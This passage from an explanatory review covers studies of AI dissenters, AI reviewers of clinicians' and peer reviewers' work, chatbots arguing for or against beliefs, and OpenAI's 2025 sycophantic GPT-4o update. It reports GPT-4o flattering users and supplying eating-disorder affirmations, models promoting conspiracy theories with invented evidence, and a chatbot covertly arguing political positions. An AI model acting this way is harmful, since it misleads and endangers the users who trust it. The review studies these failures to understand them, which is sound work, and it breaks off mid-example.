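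In panels of five, one dissenter again made people less likely to switch, though the difference was clear only in the reoffending and dating tasks. When the panel split three to two, people's accuracy didn't improve, and their confidence fell in the income and reoffending tasks. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion. Some loss of confidence is appropriate when advisers are so divided, but several participants described disagreement among the AIs as confusing.

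### Do people discount an objection they know is synthetic?

The seniors in Lee's experiment dismissed objections because they came from an AI. The design students in Han and Martelaro's *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) also knew that an AI had written the objections, but they mostly took them seriously.

The 45 students were redesigning a city website where residents report problems such as potholes and graffiti. After a first draft, a third reviewed their own work, and another third followed written instructions for thinking about conflicts between the people affected. The rest received objections from an AI agent, each from the point of view of someone the design might affect. After four objections, these students marked which were useful and which parts of the design they wanted the agent to challenge further or leave alone, and then received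 four more.

| Average per student | Own review | Written instructions | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| New ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Reconsidered what makes a design effective (1–7) | 4.00 | 5.47 | 5.47 |
| Activity changed their design thinking (1–7) | 3.60 | 4.13 | 5.33 |

Students made some edits in response to particular objections. One student had planned a chatbot to resolve residents' questions online. The agent objected that older people might not use a smartphone or computer, so the student changed the chatbot to pass conversations on to the city's call centre. Another student removed two features that gave priority to the most active users after the agent warned that the site could become a popularity contest.

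The agent and the written instructions produced similar numbers of edits, so much of the benefit may come from having to consider other people's objections, however they are supplied. Few students in any group rethought the goal of the design. Nobody independently judged whether the final designs were better, so the extra edits show that students engaged with the task, but not that their designs improved.

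Students could also protect their favourite ideas by moving them into an area that the agent didn't criticise, and 11 of the 15 who used the agent moved some ideas there. Several of these ideas involved chatbots or other uses of AI. This control may have made the criticism easier to bear, but it also let students shield the assumptions that most needed a challenge. Some felt more confident because their ideas had been "tested" against the agent. Han and Martelaro warn against this conclusion because invented objections can't replace the opinions of real residents.

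The students had fewer reasons than the seniors to dismiss the AI. They worked alone, so they could change their minds without giving way to anyone. The same is true of a professional whose work an AI checks in private. The objections were also about specific features that the students could change immediately. One student found it "just so hard not to think about these points". Participants in Chiang's groups often answered the advocate's questions, but some decided to ignore it ("Let the devil dance by its own," one wrote) when it repeated itself.

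### Can an AI's objection be authentic?

Chiang and colleagues hoped that language models could offer genuine opposing views without making any group member uncomfortable. But they told the model which side to oppose, so it was a devil's advocate by the usual definition, however convincing it sounded. The AI in Lee's experiment had a similar role. Some seniors noticed that its position shifted with the group's, which made it seem to disagree for the sake of disagreeing. Nemeth's authentic dissenters held to one position, and she thinks persistence is part of what makes people ask whether they might be wrong.

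The advisers in Tsuchiya and Baba's study come closer to authentic dissent, because their disagreement reflected their own predictions. Arguably even this isn't authentic, since a statistical model has no beliefs and takes no social risk by disagreeing, and no current AI qualifies if authentic dissent requires courage. But if the purpose of dissent is to inform the group, whether the AI believes its objection matters less than whether it would have agreed had the case been different.

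A group can get sincere dissent from an AI by asking for its judgement before telling it what the members think, and by letting it object only when it disagrees. Both its objections and its agreement would then be evidence about the decision. But it would stay silent whenever it shared the group's mistake, while an AI assigned to play devil's advocate would still object and might find the flaw. Using both could make sense, as long as the group knows which kind of objection it is reading.

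None of these experiments shows how much that knowledge matters, because none gave people the same AI objection with different explanations of where it came from. Researchers could test this with Nemeth's method by showing every group the same script. They could tell some groups that an operator had instructed the AI to object, others that the AI had reached its view independently, and a third set that the words came from a colleague. If the task had a right answer, the experiment would also show whether authentic dissent makes groups more accurate, which the older research did not establish.

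## AI reviewers of clinicians' and peer reviewers' work

In the group experiments, the AI joined the discussion while people were still making up their minds. An AI can also check a decision after a professional has made it, commenting only where it finds a problem. A chain of clinics in Nairobi and a conference that publishes AI research have tried this on a large scale in real work.

### Traffic lights in the consulting room

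Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year of supervised practice, and who often have no senior colleague to consult. In February 2024 Penda gave the officers a button that sent their notes to a language model for comment. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often disregarded correct advice.

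In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) evaluated the earlier tool's replacement, AI Consult, which runs without the clinician pressing a button. Whenever a clinician finishes part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, GPT-4o reads the record so far and returns a colour. Green means no concerns. Yellow marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red marks a safety problem and opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though she can leave her decision unchanged.

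The developers first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and felt uncomfortable taking it back, so the developers moved the check earlier. An early prompt can also change the examination. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer, credits the tool with helping her catch signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

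From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. For the other half it ran silently, so researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. The study covered 39,849 visits according to its abstract, but its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, who knew nothing about the AI, rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits on five-point scales. A score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error.

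In the main part of the study, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that, by the panel's standards, diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between pairs of them ranged from 0.22 to 0.29. Since they didn't know which visits had involved the AI, their disagreements shouldn't have favoured either group. A more serious limitation is that they saw only the written records. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement, especially the 32% drop in history-taking errors, may be better record-keeping. OpenAI, which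 makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

### Getting clinicians to act on the alerts

At first the alerts changed little. The group that could see them and the group that could not both finished 35% to 40% of visits with a red alert unresolved. This was partly because the software slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, and because some clinicians completed their records after the patient had gone to collect medicines.

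Penda's engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. From March, its managers ran a campaign to get clinicians to use the tool. They appointed an enthusiast at each clinic, coached clinicians individually, and told each one how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

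| Reduction in errors with AI Consult | First month | During the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Tests ordered | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

In the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. The campaign probably helped, but Penda was also improving the software that month and did not randomly assign clinics to receive the campaign.

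Clinicians seem to have learned from the alerts too. The share of visits in which the AI's first response to at least one part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. Clinicians in the AI group may have been making fewer mistakes, or learned to write records that the software wouldn't flag. Those who ignored the most alerts improved for a while and then got worse again.

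### Better records, but no clear benefit to patients

Korom and colleagues couldn't show that fewer errors led to healthier patients. About a week after their visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A second trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026), had patients' health as its main outcome. It randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,347 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably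 reverses the direction of the difference because the two groups' patients were spread so unevenly across clinics. One clinic, for instance, contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other.

The researchers estimate that the AI's effect is between 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients and one more, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible. Since about 98% of patients did well with or without the AI, there was little room for improvement, and detecting a modest effect on deaths or hospital admissions would require more than 100,000 patients.

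Experts who read 2,000 of the records again preferred those written with the AI. The odds that they judged a diagnosis or treatment plan appropriate were more than 70% higher when the AI was used. But the AI made no clear difference to several practices, including antibiotic use in patients with fever and the treatment of high blood pressure. The trial supports the earlier finding about records but weakens the case that better records lead to better health, at least within two weeks.

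One possible reason is that clinicians often didn't take the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 72% of cases, which must include many where the clinician followed the advice only in part. Clinicians in this trial had no added incentives to use the tool, and the first study suggests that its effect is smaller without them.

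### Asking peer reviewers to be specific

Scientists who review each other's papers also work under pressure, and authors complain about vague criticisms such as "not novel". In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested an AI system that gave reviewers feedback on their reviews at ICLR 2025, an AI conference that received 44,831 reviews of 11,553 papers. They randomly selected about half of the reviews for feedback, which arrived an hour after the reviewer submitted. Of the 22,467 reviews selected, 18,946 received comments. Most of the others received none because the system rated them good enough already.

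The AI asked reviewers to make vague points specific, pointed them to parts of the paper that might already answer a question, and asked them to reword unprofessional remarks. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The AI replied that the paper already gave results for one version, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about a newer version and a particular dataset. The AI didn't see reviewers' scores and could not add its own criticisms. It rarely pointed out misunderstandings, because it could do so only if it was certain of the error and quoted the passage that proved it. Almost all of its challenges therefore concerned how reviewers expressed their objections rather than whether the objections were right.

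Among reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their review, compared with 9.4% of those not selected to receive it. Two AI researchers then compared 100 revised reviews with the originals without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. This comparison favors the system because it included only reviews that had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. Revised reviews were also about 80 words longer on average, and the paper cites evidence that people overrate long reviews.

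The feedback had small effects on the later stages of review. Authors' replies to reviewers averaged 855 words if the reviewer had been selected for feedback and 807 otherwise, and reviewers' answers averaged 116 and 110 words. During this exchange, 31.7% of reviewers with feedback changed a score, compared with 30.6% of those without. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of the rest, a difference that could be chance. Acceptance rates don't measure the quality of decisions, because a conference could choose better papers while accepting the same number.

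In 2026 another AI conference, ICML, moved the check even earlier by letting authors get AI comments before they submitted, when they could still repair a proof or run another experiment.

### Why it matters who goes first

At both Penda and ICLR, the professional commits to a view before the AI comments on it. The usual argument for this order is that a first answer pulls later judgements towards it. If a doctor sees the AI's diagnosis first, she may never form her own to compare it with, which is dangerous when the AI is wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

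Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of making people think before relying on an AI. People had to decide before seeing its suggestion, ask for the suggestion, or wait for it to appear. In the study of 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance more than explaining the AI's suggestions did. People who already enjoyed thinking hard benefited most, according to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*.

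However, people who decide first also resist good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 kinds of abnormality in X-rays of dogs. Those who recorded their own findings first agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds when it disagreed. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so ignoring it made their findings less accurate than they could have been. Those who saw the AI's findings from the start did only slightly better, because they also copied its mistakes.

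The more confident people are, the less likely they are to adopt an AI's answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyses 206 cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence, on a five-point scale, multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 0.58, after allowing for which of the two was right. If half of the people with a confidence of 2 switched, about 37% would switch at 3 and 25% at 4. The analysis was unplanned and involved only 27 people, but it suggests that asking people to commit firmly to an answer first can lead them to defend what began as a tentative guess.

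For doctors working with a strong model, the order of opinions may matter less. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 physicians diagnose written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. The physicians scored 75% without the AI, 82% when it gave a second opinion and 85% when it gave the first. The difference between 82% and 85% was not significant, but physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Second opinions improved those decisions in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. As in many of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, neither arrangement beat the AI alone, which scored 87%.

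Deciding before seeing the AI's advice therefore makes most sense when the professional is at least as good as the AI, or when the AI's mistakes are especially dangerous. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed had people decide, see advice and decide again, so research on reliance rarely tests showing people the advice first.

### The AI can anchor on the professional

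Letting the professional go first creates a second problem, because the AI usually reads her answer before giving its own and can be influenced by it. Everett and colleagues told their model to analyse each case independently. But in a sample of cases where it saw the physician's answer first, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

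In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 configurations of language models on 61 published cases. They showed the models notes from an imaginary clinician who had missed the correct diagnosis. On average, the models then included the correct diagnosis in their own lists 5.4 percentage points less often. GPT-4o, the model behind AI Consult, had the largest drop, at 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro had almost none. GPT-4o also repeated most of the clinician's harmful suggestions, including 78% of those that could have killed the patient.

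AI Consult may be less vulnerable, because it is instructed to find faults in the record rather than write its own diagnosis. It also checks the symptoms and test results before the clinician enters a diagnosis. But when it checks the diagnosis, it starts from the clinician's answer. More deliberate models were often harder to mislead, but Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because late warnings are of little use. A simpler remedy is to tell the model that the clinician is unsure. With three newer models, this restored the accuracy lost to misleading notes.

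### False alarms, missed errors and lost time

People who receive too many warnings start to ignore them, including the important ones, a problem doctors call alert fatigue. Early versions of Penda's AI tool raised red alerts whenever a patient's history was incomplete, and avoiding them would have required far longer notes than clinicians could write. Another fault made closing one alert trigger the next check, which created a loop of alerts. Some irritation remained after these repairs, and one clinician complained that the AI objected to injections "even after documenting that my patient vomits everything".

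Raising the threshold for an alert reduces interruptions but lets more mistakes through. The table shows how often the physician panel found an error, grouped by the AI's last response in the visit. It includes visits in which the clinician couldn't see the colour.

| AI's last response | Error in diagnosis | Error in treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 21% | 34% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Red | 46% | 68% |

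The colours are clearly informative, but a third of the treatments given a green tick contained an error by the panel's standards, and more than half of the diagnoses left in red had no meaningful error. Not all of those red alerts were false alarms, since advice can be reasonable even when the original decision was acceptable.

ICLR's system used one model to filter out trivial comments that might annoy reviewers. Reviewers still adopted only 17.7% of the system's suggestions, and those who revised their reviews adopted a larger share when they received fewer suggestions.

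The effect on time is less clear. In the first Penda study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it, and the gap was widest in visits with many checks. In the later trial, the median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups. Fogliato's radiologists took no longer when they had to decide first, although they rated the AI as less useful. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study likewise gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most.

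## Chatbots that argue against a person's beliefs

Clinicians and peer reviewers generally want to hear about their mistakes, but someone who has believed for years that the government staged a terrorist attack may not. Psychologists have long worried that contradicting such a person makes them more certain. If so, an AI that challenges its users could strengthen the beliefs it argues against.

### Does contradiction harden beliefs?

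The worry that challenging people's beliefs will entrench them goes back to an experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979). They gave 48 students, half for the death penalty and half against it, descriptions of two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other suggesting that it doesn't. Each side found flaws in the study that contradicted its view and accepted the other, and both sides said they now held their original view more strongly. The researchers asked the students how their views had changed, which is weaker evidence than measuring those views before and after.

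Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler (2010) described what they called the backfire effect. Participants read a news story suggesting that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion, and some also read a correction. Conservatives who read the correction were more likely to believe Iraq had had the weapons than conservatives who did not. The effect didn't appear on every topic, but it became famous as proof that facts don't change minds.

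Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019) then looked for the backfire effect in five experiments with more than 10,000 people and 52 issues. Corrections usually moved people towards the facts, even when the facts reflected badly on their own party. Wood and Porter saw signs of a backfire only on the issue of Iraq's weapons, and these disappeared when they asked a simpler question. By 2021 Nyhan himself had concluded that backfire effects are rare.

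Exposure to opposing opinions may harden people's views. Christopher Bail and colleagues (2018) paid Republicans and Democrats to follow a Twitter bot that spent a month retweeting politicians and commentators from the other side. Republicans became more conservative, and Democrats became slightly more liberal, though chance could explain the Democrats' shift. Wood and Porter had corrected particular factual claims, whereas these participants saw partisan messages that didn't respond to anything they had said. A chatbot can respond to what its user says, so this result is weak evidence about how a conversation with one would affect people's views.

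### Rebutting a believer's own reasons

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that attempts to correct conspiracy theories fail because they are too general. Two people may believe the same theory because of different evidence, and a standard rebuttal may address neither person's reasons.

Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that had persuaded them. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis excluded anyone who began below 50. The model then received each person's reasons and rating. It argued against the theory over three rounds of conversation with 60% of participants. The rest formed a control group and discussed the American medical system, firefighters,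 or whether dogs are better than cats with the model. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI, and the conversations lasted about eight minutes.

In the first experiment, which had 774 participants, belief fell by 21% in the treatment group and 1% in the control group, a difference of 16.8 points on the scale. In the treatment group, 27% of people ended up below the midpoint, compared with 2% of the control group. The difference in a second, larger experiment was 12.3 points. The researchers followed up with the first experiment's participants after ten days and after two months, and found no significant recovery in belief. The effect would still be 12.7 points even if everyone who missed the follow-up had gone back to their original belief.

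The researchers found no sign of a general backfire. They divided participants by characteristics such as age, trust in AI and strength of belief, and estimated that belief fell on average in every subgroup, by between about 7 and 21 points. Some individuals may have become more certain, but too few to reverse the result in any of these groups.

The psychologist Kerem Oktar, interviewed by Nautilus, objects that some beliefs tie people to a family, religion or party, and that information alone shouldn't have a large effect on such beliefs. The results partly support him, since the effect shrank to 5.8 points among people who called the theory extremely important to their understanding of the world. The participants also took online surveys for money, and the most committed believers may never agree to the conversation.

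Costello and colleagues also checked whether the AI was making people's beliefs more accurate or just less conspiratorial. A professional fact-checker rated 128 claims the AI made in a sample of conversations, and found 127 true and one misleading. About 1% of participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. The AI had the same instructions to argue against these, but belief in them did not fall. The group was tiny, so this is only weak evidence that the AI was less able to talk people out of true beliefs.

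In June 2026 the journal *Science* attached a warning to the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that an error in merging code had added spurious rows to the public dataset. The researchers released corrected files in September as *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The two samples now contain 748 and 1,346 people, and the summary still reports a fall in belief of about 20%. The more detailed figures from 2024 predate the correction, so small differences between them deserve little weight. Nyhan, who was not on the team, reports in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

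### Facts, tone or tailoring

Several things in a conversation with a chatbot might change a person's mind: the evidence, how the AI presents it, how well it fits the person's own reasons, and the fact that the speaker is a machine. *Just the facts* varied these conversations in eight ways with 1,297 people. The effect persisted when the AI told people it was trying to change their minds, when it kept its answers short, and when it offered information without otherwise trying to persuade. It disappeared only when the AI had to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence.

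The speaker's identity seems to matter little. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* tested this with 955 people. The conversations worked whether or not people recognised the AI as an AI, according to PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*.

Facts may not be the only thing that helps, however. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* dealt with theories about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump, which some Democrats thought was fake and some Republicans thought was an inside job. People who discussed their theory with an AI ended up believing it 0.38 standard deviations less than people who had read a fact sheet or discussed something else. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, they were also half as likely to believe conspiracy theories about it. According to an analysis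 of the conversations, the AI's encouragement of caution and critical thinking helped, as did its facts. That is plausible for a recent event, since there were fewer established facts to cite.

The importance of tailoring rebuttals to a person's reasons is harder to judge, because a conversation also differs from a fact sheet in length and in the amount of evidence it covers. A cleaner test would give some people rebuttals written for someone else who believes the same theory.

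### Arguing for wrong answers

If people respond to evidence that sounds convincing, an AI might persuade them just as easily with false evidence. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a quiz. Each of 888 people answered ten two-choice questions on topics such as trivia and forecasts of future events. Some worked alone, while others chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for persuading them. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

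| Correct answers | Persuader argues for right answer | Persuader argues for wrong answer | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |

People working alone got 70.2% right. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for wrong ones, while the paid humans raised or lowered it by 7.8 points. Claude was more persuasive, but when it argued for right and wrong answers equally often, its partners did slightly worse than people working alone. By these figures, talking to Claude would improve accuracy only if it argued for the right answer more than 55% of the time. The quiz takers heard only one side. In the experiments on debate, a second AI arguing the opposite case prevented most losses of this kind.

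The quiz takers got better at resisting Claude's wrong answers as they went along. Claude's success with wrong answers declined by 1.6 points per question, while its success with right answers did not significantly change. Participants who had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it went along with Claude less often afterwards, 60.5% of the time compared with 72.6% before. Human persuaders didn't lose influence in this way. Quiz takers could test Claude on questions they knew the answers to, which people asking about an unfamiliar subject can't do.

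### Models that argue for conspiracies

In the conspiracy experiments of 2024, the AI was only asked to argue against false beliefs. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 3,996 Americans in which a model argued either for or against a conspiracy theory. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about. An automated check rated 91% of the theories in the first three studies false. The table shows how far belief moved on the same scale of 0 to 100.

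| Model | Instructed to argue for the theory | Instructed to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o instructed to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |

The AI was not consistently more persuasive when it argued for the truth, except when its instructions required accuracy. GPT-4o tried to promote the conspiracy theory in 97% of conversations, with or without its ordinary safeguards. One participant's confidence that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supported the theory with invented evidence.

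In the first two studies, people also rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and less adversarial than the one that argued against it, and thought its arguments were stronger. (In one sentence, the paper reports the opposite for the four studies combined, but its abstract and discussion repeat the finding from the first two studies.) People already half believed the theory, so they may have liked this AI partly because it agreed with them.

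Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments cut the harm by about two-thirds. In 15% of conversations, the model no longer argued for the theory, and sometimes it argued against it. When it did argue for the theory, it could still mislead people by choosing true facts that suggested a false conclusion and leaving out their context, which a fact-checker who examines one claim at a time would miss. Without any special instruction, GPT-5.2 argued against conspiracy theories in most conversations when asked to promote them, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a persuasive model that mostly refuses to promote conspiracy theories, though the other three companies' models in the table had not been built that way.

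Costello and colleagues found two more reasons for optimism. First, a second conversation, in which the AI corrected its false claims, left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. The participant who had reached 99% dropped to 10%. But this correction came immediately and told people that the AI had misled them, and someone deceived by a chatbot outside the study may never get one. Second, after the AI argued against a theory, the proportion of participants willing to share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for the theory, that proportion rose by only about nine points, which could be chance. People may be more careful about what they repeat than about what they privately believe.

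Participants had chosen theories they were unsure about, so the study shows how easily an AI can sway undecided people. It leaves open whether an AI could make committed believers more certain or persuade firm sceptics.

### Better persuaders than expert humans

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) matched members of the British public with an AI or a human for a text conversation about a policy, typically lasting 14 minutes. Compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, ordinary online workers moved people's agreement by 4.7 points out of 100, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite debaters (four of them world champions) by 8.3, and AI by about 13. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for weeks and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Practising against the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results.

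These conversations are further evidence against a general backfire effect. Of the people who initially opposed the position the AI defended, 48% ended up supporting it.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It sent almost 300 words at a time with almost no delay, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. Liu and colleagues had attributed Claude's success in their quiz partly to the conviction in its writing, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AIs used fewer emphatic words than the humans did.

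Across the different kinds of persuader, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. This suggests that users may not filter out an AI's bad arguments for themselves.

Five to ten months later, the AI's influence had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered the follow-up, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable. The conspiracy experiments found no such fading, but they followed people for only two months and tested factual beliefs rather than policy opinions. It is unclear which of these differences explains why the results differ.

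### One open argument against eight weeks of hints

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and gave participants four weeks to get used to it. They then divided 3,160 people into three groups for another eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

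The researchers counted support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a hypothetical vote in favour. The open conversation moved the vote by 21 percentage points in the direction the AI argued (95% confidence interval 17 to 25). Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, which could be due to chance (−1.6 to 3.7). On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert campaign had a small effect of 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the open conversation's 0.36.

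One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the argument was still only 0.068 standard deviations. The covert passages that mentioned basic income were typically 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open conversation, and they appeared while the user was thinking about something else.

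Secrecy was probably not the obstacle. In an earlier part of the study, everyone discussed social media with the chatbot, which the researchers had covertly instructed to take a favourable view with some participants. Opinions in that group moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later. A company that wanted larger effects could have its chatbot raise the chosen subject more often, but users might notice. Even with this restrained version, people in the covert group found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

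The 21-point shift is immediate, and the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that much of it would fade. The shift also doesn't show whether anyone ended up with a better opinion. The AI argued against whatever each person already thought, so it moved supporters of basic income towards opposing it and opponents towards supporting it. It therefore misled one of the two groups, whether basic income is a good policy or a bad one. Velez and colleagues could measure persuasion in both groups, but they had no correct answers to show whether either group's opinions had improved. The quiz did have correct answers, and the same model made people more accurate on some questions and less accurate on others, depending on which answer it had to defend.

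## The GPT-4o update and why training on approval produces agreement

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the AI which side to take. An ordinary assistant tends to take its user's side without being told to. For a few days in April 2025, ChatGPT did this so much that OpenAI withdrew the update responsible. The company then published two accounts of what went wrong, which show how a developer can make a model more sycophantic without meaning to.

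### Four days in April

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI began releasing a new version on 24 April and finished the next day. It expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the two accounts, that it wanted the default personality to feel more intuitive and work better across different tasks.

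Users complained that the new version flattered them and agreed with almost anything. DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report of one person who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". OpenAI acknowledges in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

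By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using people's feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately. One of them added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the thumbs data probably made the model more sycophantic, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

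### Why the tests missed it

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's personality and of skills such as mathematics and coding, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with malicious users, so a model that flattered well-meaning users would pass them. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it.

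That last result was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, people's choices between pairs of answers, and how much they use the product. The company had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up clicks. If users give a thumbs-up to flattering answers, that bias will both distort the training and improve the test result.

The only warning came from the expert testers who chat with each new model before release, some of whom felt that its behaviour was "slightly off". OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company hadn't asked the testers to look for it, and none of the tests required for release measured it. Because the test results were good, OpenAI released the update despite a few experts' unease, a decision it later described as the wrong call.

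### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Even a weak preference for agreement can have a large effect on a model. Suppose a woman asks an assistant about her plan to open a second café. One possible answer points out that she has forgotten to include the rent, and another congratulates her on a bold idea.

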